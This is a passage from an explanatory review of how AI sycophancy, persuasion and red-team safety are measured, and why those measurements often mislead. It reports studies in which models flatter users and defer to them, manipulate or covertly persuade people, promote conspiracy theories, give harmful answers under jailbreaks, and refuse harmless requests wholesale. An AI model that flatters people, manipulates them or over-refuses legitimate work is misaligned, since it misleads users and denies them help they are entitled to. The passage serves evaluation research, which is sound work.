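| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

Under the accuracy prompt, Gemini largely stopped flattering people and started ignoring what they told it about themselves. A test of sycophancy alone would miss the second change and make the prompt look like a near-complete fix. Across the eight models, about half of the support failures under this prompt were serious. The combined prompt avoided most of the damage, but the researchers had tuned it against their own rules and do not know how well it would work elsewhere.

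All three rows are for the same Gemini model, so a FIGS score reflects both a model and its instructions, as GPT-4.5's Turing test results did. A company that writes its own instructions cannot assume the published score will apply.

All the main results came from one judge and one simulated user. On conversations held back for checking, the judge's agreement with human raters was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for support, where 1 is perfect, which is about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Using other models as the simulated user barely changed sycophancy rates, but stronger simulators exposed more support failures.

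The scenarios are also synthetic and deliberately hard. The researchers wrote two versions of each, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that one. Failure rates in ordinary use are therefore probably lower. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of the eight models tested, so the comparison somewhat disadvantages it.

FIGS has a rule against stubbornness, which requires a model to change its position when the user supplies good evidence. No model broke this rule in the 16 main runs. Current models may update readily, but in the trial with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model's first answer was often already right, so the new evidence did not call for a change. Nobody has yet shown that FIGS would detect a stubborn model, and the simplest way to find out would be to test it on one.

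### What people see as sycophantic

Tests like these rely on researchers' ideas of sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues objected in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the research had not examined how people perceive sycophancy. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, using psychologists' methods for building questionnaires.

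They started with 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research. In the first study, 291 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated how well the statements described the chatbot. The team tried 16 statements on another 291 people, cut them to eight, and confirmed the result with 295 more. The eight statements fall into three factors, or groups that people tend to answer alike:

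- *Uncritical agreement* covers supporting the user's view, not disagreeing and not questioning their assumptions.
- *Obsequiousness* covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces.
- *Excitement* covers enthusiasm for the conversation and for engaging with the user.

To validate the scale, the team used conversations in which the chatbot was told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. In the second study, the flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92. Ratings from three language models using the same questionnaire also differed clearly between the two kinds of chatbot.

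These results are good evidence that people can recognise a chatbot told to flatter them. They are much weaker evidence of whether a chatbot bases its judgements on the facts, because none of the eight statements mentions whether the user was right. A chatbot can lower its sycophancy score by disagreeing with everything, and one that agrees with a sensible user will look worse than one that quibbles.

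People also tended to see the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24 in the two studies. The link came from excitement (0.45 in both studies) and uncritical agreement (0.34 in both). Obsequiousness was almost unrelated to perceived empathy. People trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more, while uncritical agreement made no difference to trust.

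Users who rate a model may mark it down for obvious flattery, but they have little reason to mark it down for agreeing too easily, and may even give it credit for empathy. A developer who picks the model that users find most understanding could therefore pick a more sycophantic one. The participants in these studies read other people's conversations, and Rehani and colleagues suggest that people may notice sycophancy even less in their own.

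### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI relied on users' ratings in this way when it released a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. OpenAI reported that its usual offline evaluations had also generally looked good. The expert testers who felt something was off were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as models that mirror their users and users who become emotionally reliant on models, but that work did not yet inform release decisions. The update had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

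The testers' unease was vague, but they were looking for problems. OpenAI concluded that it had made the wrong decision, and said it would in future block a release over such concerns even when the trial with users looked good.

A test like SycEval might not have stopped the update, because a model can fuel people's anger and still answer every medical question correctly. ELEPHANT, which comes closer to measuring such behaviour, appeared the following month.

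### One trait or several?

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use "sycophancy" for very different things. Forty-four of the papers covered models that openly abandon a correct answer, while only one covered models that subtly defer to a user's supposed abilities, for example by lowering their standards.

They also surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. The experts disagreed about what it is. When they rated 24 behaviours, agreement between individual experts was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but on average they were close to neutral about softer forms of deference, such as leaving out criticism that might hurt.

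Syco-bench has separate tests for taking the user's side in a dispute, mirroring the user's views, judging an idea differently depending on whose it is, and going along with delusions. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) report in *PARROT* that the correlations between these tests were below 0.3. These weak correlations also suggest that sycophancy is several separate traits, though unreliable tests of a single trait could produce them too.

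Huang and Zhang have stronger evidence, because they kept the questions the same and varied only the user's reply. When the user stated a contrary opinion, the ranking of ten models was similar across different wordings, with an average correlation of 0.82. When the user disputed the answer without offering another, the correlation across wordings was 0.88. But the rankings for opinions and disputes were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini's verdicts moved by 38 points after a fairly confident opinion and by 5 after a mild dispute, while Claude Haiku 4.5's moved by 13 and 22. The two rankings became more alike when models had to answer yes or no, so some of the difference depends on the answer format.

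Ye and colleagues also point out that SycEval ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model and ELEPHANT ranked it as the least. The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, because SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT tested the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The best evidence that sycophancy is a single trait comes from the Social Sycophancy Scale, where all eight statements loaded on one general factor. However, the researchers had instructed the chatbots to both agree and flatter, so the two would occur together in those conversations even if an ordinary model could do one without the other. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal states to increase or decrease its agreement and its praise separately.

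Until someone shows that different kinds of sycophancy are more closely related, a low score supports only a claim about the kind that the test covers. PARROT gives models multiple-choice questions along with a false claim from a supposed expert. GPT-4 adopted the false answer 80% of the time and GPT-5 only 4%, which is a useful improvement. But Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

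A California bill proposed in 2026, SB 1119, would define excessive sycophancy as behaviour likely to impair a user's autonomy or decision-making. SycEval, SYCON Bench, ELEPHANT and FIGS cannot establish whether a model meets that definition, because they score the model's responses and not their effects on users.

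## Persuasion studies

Persuasion studies are meant to measure how a model's words affect an audience. But many involve no real audience, and the rest differ in which effect they measure.

Suppose a charity wants to know whether a chatbot could win it more support. The cheapest test is to have a judge rate how persuasive the chatbot's messages sound. The charity could also have a second language model, called a *simulated persuadee*, play a member of the public and say whether it has changed its mind. With more money, it could recruit people, ask how much they support the charity before and after a chat, and count how much they give. It could also check months later whether the effect had lasted. Each measure comes closer than the one before to what the charity wants to know, and a chatbot that does well on an earlier measure may fail on a later one.

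Regulators face the same choice. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, makers of the most capable models commit to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but the assessment could use any of these measures.

### Nine methods and seven winners

Relying on automated measures of persuasion would be less of a problem if they all gave the same answer. To test whether they do, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published methods on the same 15 models. They used GPT-4.1 mini for nearly every simulated persuadee and GPT-4o for every LLM judge, so that these choices would not cause differences between the methods. They also measured each model's general capability with one test of knowledge and one of instruction following. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each method's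 ranking of the models and their ranking by capability.

| Method | The model's task | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite Text | Make a person's text more persuasive | A program trained on human judgements prefers the new version | 0.58 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | An LLM judge prefers it to GPT-4's justification | 0.65 |
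| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into something harmless | An LLM judge rates the attempt as effective | 0.50 |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | The persuadee reports more support | 0.90 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | The persuadee reports a stronger intention | 0.63 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | The persuadee gives the false answer | −0.57 |
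| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | The other debaters adopt it | Not calculated |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist | The persuadee donates imaginary money | −0.04 |
| MakeMeSay | Get a codeword into the conversation | The persuadee says it without noticing | 0.58 |

MakeMePay does not measure whether people would act, because the donor is a language model with no money to lose. Benign Request records whether the persuadee agreed to the request, but its score depends only on the judge's opinion of the attempt.

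Seven different models came first across the nine methods. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two methods and last on another. Dementaviciute and colleagues set aside Mislead Debate because its results were unstable, and found an average rank correlation of 0.25 among the other eight. Correcting for random error raised the average only to 0.29, so more test questions would not have raised it much. The methods have poor convergent validity as measures of a single ability.

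The methods agreed mostly about weak models. Among the ten smaller models, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.35, because most methods put the smallest models near the bottom. Among the five frontier models, which worry regulators most, it was 0.00. Five models are very few to rank, but a regulator who used one of these methods to find the most persuasive frontier model could easily have got a different answer with another method.

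Some of the agreement also reflected general capability. Subjective Opinion's ranking of the models was closer to the capability tests' rankings than to any other persuasion method's. Controlling for capability reduced the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15. A persuasive model probably needs to be capable, so a link between the two is not in itself a flaw. But a developer who already has knowledge test results learns little more from a high score on Subjective Opinion.

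### Ability and willingness

Another reason for the disagreement is that some models refuse some of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay. It also refused nearly every episode of MakeMePay, as did OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave a refusal zero, the score for an attempt that persuades nobody. A model's average score is then a product of two things:

average score = P(model tries) × average score when it tries

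The probability that a model tries measures its willingness, and its average score when it does try measures its ability. Fable was among the top two models on four of the five methods that call for ordinary persuasion, and among the bottom two on all three stable methods that call for manipulation. Someone who saw only the manipulation scores might have concluded that Fable was bad at persuading. When the researchers excluded refusals, the average correlation between methods rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

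That correction did not account for models that decline without saying so. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim it was supposed to defend. When it did argue for the claim, the persuadee gave the false answer 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If the paragraphs that corrected the claim never misled anyone, its overall score would be about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model that always argued for the claim and succeeded half the time would score 50% and appear more dangerous.

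The 91% figure may overstate how persuasive GPT-5.6 Sol is, because the false claims it agreed to defend may have been easier to make believable. Still, much of False Claim's original ranking reflected how often models declined. Its average correlation with the other methods rose from −0.26 to 0.38 when the researchers counted only paragraphs in which the model complied.

Experiments with people have the same problem. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Several models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote one, so the experiment couldn't measure how convincing it would have been. Telling models to use only accurate information also made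 them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, so a single sentence in the instructions can change the result.

Whether a low score is reassuring depends on who might misuse the model. If they will only ask the released version to manipulate someone, its refusals protect people and should count. If they can get round the refusals, or retrain a model whose parameters are public, ability matters more. Developers can measure ability separately by testing a model before its final safety training, but most outside researchers only have the released version. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from success. Neither number measures how often a model tries to persuade people unasked.

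### Simulated persuadees and real people

Seven of the nine methods use a simulated persuadee, so the accuracy of their scores depends on how closely it resembles a person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested that resemblance with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue with it. Posters award a special mark to replies that change their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same post, with one reply that had earned the mark and one that had not. Eight models then played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

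The models were wrong about 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with 50% for random guessing. After correcting for chance, their agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The models were also persuaded by different kinds of replies than people were. Replies that introduced new material did better with people and worse with models. Purely emotional appeals persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24% of the time, although only about 1% of replies were purely emotional. Appeals to expertise or personal experience, when combined with other kinds of argument, worked better on models than on people. A persuader that learned from simulated persuadees could therefore learn to cite its credentials and stick closely to what the other side had already said, even though these tactics work less well on people.

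A small change to the instructions reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's typical mistake. When it played the poster, it usually erred by accepting replies that had failed to persuade the real poster, but when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it usually erred by rejecting replies that had succeeded. Chen, Chen and Li suggest that a model playing the poster gives in to the argument it reads, much as sycophantic models give in to users.

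It is hard to predict whether one stranger will change their mind, and the models had no information about the posters beyond what they had written. Some replies without the mark may also have helped to persuade the poster later in the discussion. Low agreement on single replies therefore doesn't prove that simulated persuadees would get the average effect of an argument wrong. But the models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, which weakens the common check of repeating a study with a second model. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of their methods with a Claude model as the persuadee and got similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83, but two models that differ from people in the same ways would also produce similar rankings.

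*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can score well at persuading a simulated persuadee without making any arguments. On every turn, the program writes that the proposition is true, or that it is false, and repeats the proposition. It shifted an ordinary simulated persuadee's beliefs about 8 points further on a 100-point scale than GPT-5 did with real arguments. In a contest with five frontier models, it came second, and it came first when the persuadee's prompt also described how the relevant beliefs were connected.

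The researchers then built a persuadee that keeps a numerical record of several linked beliefs and updates them by fixed rules after each message. With this persuadee, the program came last, and Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive than with the other persuadees. It is less clear whether the new persuadee behaves like a person. An LLM judge rated its conversations about as human-like as real ones, but it was barely better than the ordinary kind at reproducing particular people's final beliefs. Everyone in the study talked to GPT-5, so it is unknown how far the repeated sentence would have moved them.

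### From attitudes to actions

Asking people about their attitudes removes the doubts about simulation. In the largest experiments of this kind, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted attitudes 41% more than reading a persuasive message by the same model, so a judge who rates single messages misses part of what makes a chatbot persuasive.

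Instructing models to provide information worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models tended to persuade more when they made a larger number of checkable claims. The claims did not have to be true, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Experiments like these can also rank models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which involved 19,145 people, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, and the models as a group outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But a campaign usually wants people to vote or donate, which takes more effort or money than moving a slider.

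Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, while a control group talked to a model about something neutral. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

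The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised the average amount participants gave the organisation from their bonus payments by 8p in the first experiment. In the second, the share who directed a small charity payment to the organisation rather than to another charity rose by 6.1 points.

The researchers then asked whether the approaches that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, which tested five models with three kinds of conversation each, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting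 signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model choose among the strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points.

The two correlations are based on only fifteen and eight data points. By a standard formula, the first is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.47 and 0.55, and the second with one between −0.60 and 0.79. The eight strategies were also similarly good at getting signatures, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. The correlations therefore don't show a relationship, but they don't rule out a moderately strong one either. They also compare conditions, not individuals, so we can't tell from them whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

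Other results make it more plausible that effects on attitudes and actions really differ. Conditions in which people said they had learned more had larger effects on attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. For signing, the correlations were −0.15 and −0.16. These correlations rest on the same few conditions, but the contrast is large and appeared in both experiments.

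Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues explain it with a distinction from political campaigning between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. Someone who dislikes a petition may come to dislike it less and still not sign, while a supporter may just never have been asked, and a conversation can get their signature without changing their opinion. The effects on attitudes were mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and the effects on signing were mostly among those who had. A further check suggested that this was not just because supporters had little room to move up the scale. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs a separate test. If the pattern holds up, measuring only attitudes would miss much of what a chatbot could do for a campaign trying to get its own supporters to act.

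Costello and colleagues found another gap between what people believe and what they do. Models could raise participants' belief in a conspiracy theory, but this had little effect on the mock social media posts they wrote afterwards. When the models argued against the theory, the effect on the posts was large.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro to see whether developers could look for manipulation in a model's messages instead of running experiments on people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions not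 to deceive. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

An LLM judge looked for eight tactics in the conversations about policy, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the other model. But in these conversations, the two models did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs, agreed to sign a petition or offered money. Manipulative instructions did produce more belief change on some measures in finance and health, where the team had not counted the tactics.

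Results also varied by tactic. People were less likely to move in the model's direction in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged some group or made them doubt their surroundings. These correlations do not show that appealing to guilt makes people harder to persuade, because a model may do so when someone is already resisting. Participants may also have changed their minds because of ordinary arguments in the same conversation, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from manipulation.

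Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as a harm in itself, because it bypasses a person's reasoning even when it fails. The number of manipulative tactics a model uses is still close to a direct measure of how often it manipulates, though it is a poor measure of how many people the model would win over. Results in one country were also a poor guide to results in another, since participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every comparison.

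### Real money

The best evidence that AI persuasion is not mostly a product of bad measurement comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which AI competed with people who persuade for a living. The simulated donors and contradictory tests described above might otherwise lead readers to suspect that it is.

One study recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and paid them £140 an hour. Members of the public chatted by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and 21p more after talking to the AI. The first version of the study, from June 2026, reported the AI's effect as nearly three times the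 canvassers', and the November revision reports it as more than three times. The canvassers had to type, which may not have suited them, and £1 is a small sum that participants had only just received. But the result was measured in real donations, without a judge or simulated persuadees.

The AI also shifted people's attitudes 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. Coaching did not eliminate the AI's advantage. The advantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

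People were bad at noticing when those claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A persuadee's rating of a conversation's honesty is therefore also very weak evidence of whether the claims in it were accurate.

### What lasts, and what happens outside a survey

A conversation can change someone's answer briefly without changing their mind. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants about the same issues again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after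 the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision.

How much this fading matters depends on the persuader's purpose. It matters to a charity that wants regular donors, but a fraudster needs the effect to last only until the victim sends the money, and a campaign needs it only until people vote.

In almost all these experiments, the participants were paid to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that although campaigns and intelligence agencies can all use these models, there is still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside experiments. Successful covert persuasion would be hard for outsiders to detect, so the lack of evidence is not decisive, but it is a fair challenge to treating the survey results as a forecast.

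An eight-week experiment published in November 2026 came closer to ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against people's existing view of a particular economic policy whenever that policy came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

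Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument.

The covert and open conversations differed in several ways. The covert chatbot had to hide its purpose and could argue only when the subject arose, which may not have been often. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade. The 1-point result might mean that covert arguments are weak, or that people rarely heard them. A chatbot that steered conversations towards politics might do better, though its users would be more likely to notice. The 21-point result is a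 reasonable guide to how much a chatbot can persuade someone who has agreed to listen, but forecasting its effect on an election would also require knowing how many voters would agree to listen.

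## Red-team pass rates

In *red teaming*, testers try to get a model to misbehave, for example by helping with a crime, and the model passes if they fail. Developers cite these passes as evidence that the model is safe to release.

The usual score is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts to elicit forbidden behaviour that a judge counts as successful. The pass rate is the remainder, so an attack success rate of 3% means a pass rate of 97%.

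Red teaming began as a search for examples of harmful answers, and it still works well for that. If testers can reproduce a harmful answer, they have proved that the model can give it. A failed search is harder to interpret. The model may be safe, the testers may have given up early, or the judge may have missed a harmful answer they found.

### From a threat model to a number

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe how evaluators turn a broad aim, such as keeping a model from helping criminals, into a percentage of successful attacks. Evaluators first write a *threat model*, in which they specify what counts as a harmful answer, what attackers are likely to ask for and what resources they have. Then they choose prompts and a judge, run the attacks and count the successes. A mistake at any step can make the percentage meaningless.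 For example, an evaluator could define an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus", measure that perfectly, and learn nothing about safety.

The paper sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that the quantities would be worth comparing if they were measured perfectly. A medical trial would lack it if researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. *Measurement validity* means that the reported rates accurately reflect those quantities.

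Badly chosen prompts can undermine validity before any attack begins. One study wrote 160 "harmful" prompts, and the models it tested complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack, but one of the prompts only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The study also reported success rates above 80% on its ten prompts about political activities, and presented this as a weakness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked those ten prompts against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break the policy for one, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two.

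### Counting attempts

Attack success rates usually count requests rather than attempts, and a request often counts as a success if any attempt at it works. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, then over K attempts:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each red-team attempt has an independent 1% chance of making a model fail, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is about 63%. The pass rate therefore falls from 99% with one attempt to about 37% with 100, although the model is the same.

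Published comparisons have mixed the two ways of counting. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack method scored 89% against a Llama 2 model and an older method scored 31%. The new method was counted as successful if the best of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the older one was judged on a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better. Two developers who count differently could likewise report very different rates for equally safe models.

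The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that half the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the success rate is 43%, not the 63% the formula gives. Converting a single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate therefore requires knowing how the chance of success varies across requests.

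In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. When they sampled one answer per request, their LLM judge found nothing harmful, a perfect pass rate. When they sampled 100 answers per request, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, though their own informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Defences with low reported attack success rates have failed under stronger testing, so a pass rate needs to come with a description of how hard the testers tried.

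### Refusal as a sign of safety

The simplest judge is a program that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. It measures refusal, a surface behaviour, when the target property is safety. Refusal is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be safe in any useful sense.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found a model that refused almost every request, harmful or not, under some conditions. They gave four small open models harmful requests and harmless requests on the same themes, and calculated what they call the harm gap:

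harm gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.82. When the same requests came in an unusual format, it refused 99% of both, and the gap was zero. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests in that format and 30% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have put Llama slightly ahead, although its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Its higher refusal rate is therefore not evidence that it can recognise a harmful request. Refusing everything in an unusual format may still be a sensible policy, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on that.

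Larger and newer models show a similar pattern. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three biology research prompts, which differ within each set mainly in how dangerous the organism or protein is. Nineteen models given the same prompts refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. Grok 4.20 was best at separating risky prompts from benign ones but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 separated them much less well than earlier versions and refused no more of the risky ones. The riskier prompts were still framed as legitimate research, so refusing them was not always right. But ranking the models by refusal rate would give the wrong order whether or not they should refuse the riskier prompts.

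Models can also avoid giving harmful help without refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a training method that rewards safe and helpful answers, so a model may give a safe partial answer where an older model would have refused. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna had an attack success rate of 2.7% but explicitly refused only 46.0% of the time, so about half of its answers neither refused nor gave the harmful help. A judge that looks for apologies would have counted nearly all of those as successful attacks. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) avoids this error by sorting answers into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance.

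Even when a model refuses the right requests, its refusals may depend on wording. It can learn to refuse the phrasing that benchmarks use and still answer the same request worded differently. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore wants developers to report results on reworded requests and unfamiliar kinds of attack alongside the standard score.

### Judges swayed by an apology

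An LLM judge reads the whole answer and should be harder to fool than a list of phrases. However, safe answers in its training data often begin with an apology, so it may have learned to treat the apology itself as a sign of safety.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this on 11 models from 2024 or earlier. They copied answers to safety-related prompts and added an apology and a statement of refusal to the start of each copy, leaving the rest, including any harmful content, unchanged. Each model then judged which version was safer, and the correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time. Most of the other judges tended to prefer it too, though Command R Plus nearly always called a tie and the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology.

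The effect was much weaker in a more realistic test, where judges compared answers from two different models. Adding the apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models. Using panels of judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Comparing such a judge with human ratings may not reveal the flaw. If most of the safe answers in the sample contain an apology, a judge that responds only to apologies will agree with people most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed most with people were not necessarily the hardest to bias.

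Some judges miss harm even in ordinary answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared a specialised classifier and three small LLM judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. The published error rates imply that people considered about 270 of the answers harmful (45%), while the classifier flagged about 315 (53%) and the worst LLM judge about 18 (3%). Depending on the judge, a developer could have reported an attack success rate of 53% or 3% for the same answers. The LLM judges were small models with a prompt that Gao had not tuned, so the result does not show that good LLM judges miss this much.

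### Useless answers that count as harmful

Judges also make the opposite mistake. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, complained that researchers were calling an attack successful whenever the model didn't refuse, even if its answer was no use to anyone. Their alternative asks an LLM judge whether the model refused, and how specific and how convincing its answer was on scales from 1 to 5:

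score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The overall score is 0 both for a refusal and for an answer that is as vague and unconvincing as possible.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge. For one family of attacks, Nguyen and colleagues got a success rate of 96.0% by looking for refusal phrases and 2.7% with an LLM judge following the StrongREJECT instructions. These attacks ranked first of eight by one method and last by the other. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only restated the request.

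Asking an LLM judge for a simple yes or no is not a reliable fix. The yes-or-no judge that Zhang and colleagues tried wrongly reported a successful attack in 61% to 70% of answers to harmless prompts. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six widely used judges on the same answers and found that those with more structured scoring generally did better. The best, JADES, splits a request into parts and scores the answer to each.

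An overall rate can look right even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. One of Mu's data sets had 330 answers, none of them a plain refusal, and people counted 73 as successful attacks. The published figures imply that the judge from a benchmark called JailbreakBench counted about 85, which gives a success rate of 26% instead of 22%. But about 30 of those 85 were false alarms, and the judge missed about 18 of the real successes. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out here, but they might not on another model's answers.

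Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that four automatic safety judges did little better than chance at matching human labels. Their sample was unusually hard because it contained only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out plain refusals that are easy to classify. The result therefore does not estimate how often judges err overall. It does apply to attacks that generate many answers and keep the one a judge scores as most harmful, since these attacks select for harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for these errors.

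Whether a useless answer should count as harmful depends on the target property. Schwinn and colleagues labelled an answer harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. That suits a test of willingness, but a test of how much a criminal would gain from the model must check whether the instructions work. If a model passes the second test only because it is incompetent, a more capable successor may fail.

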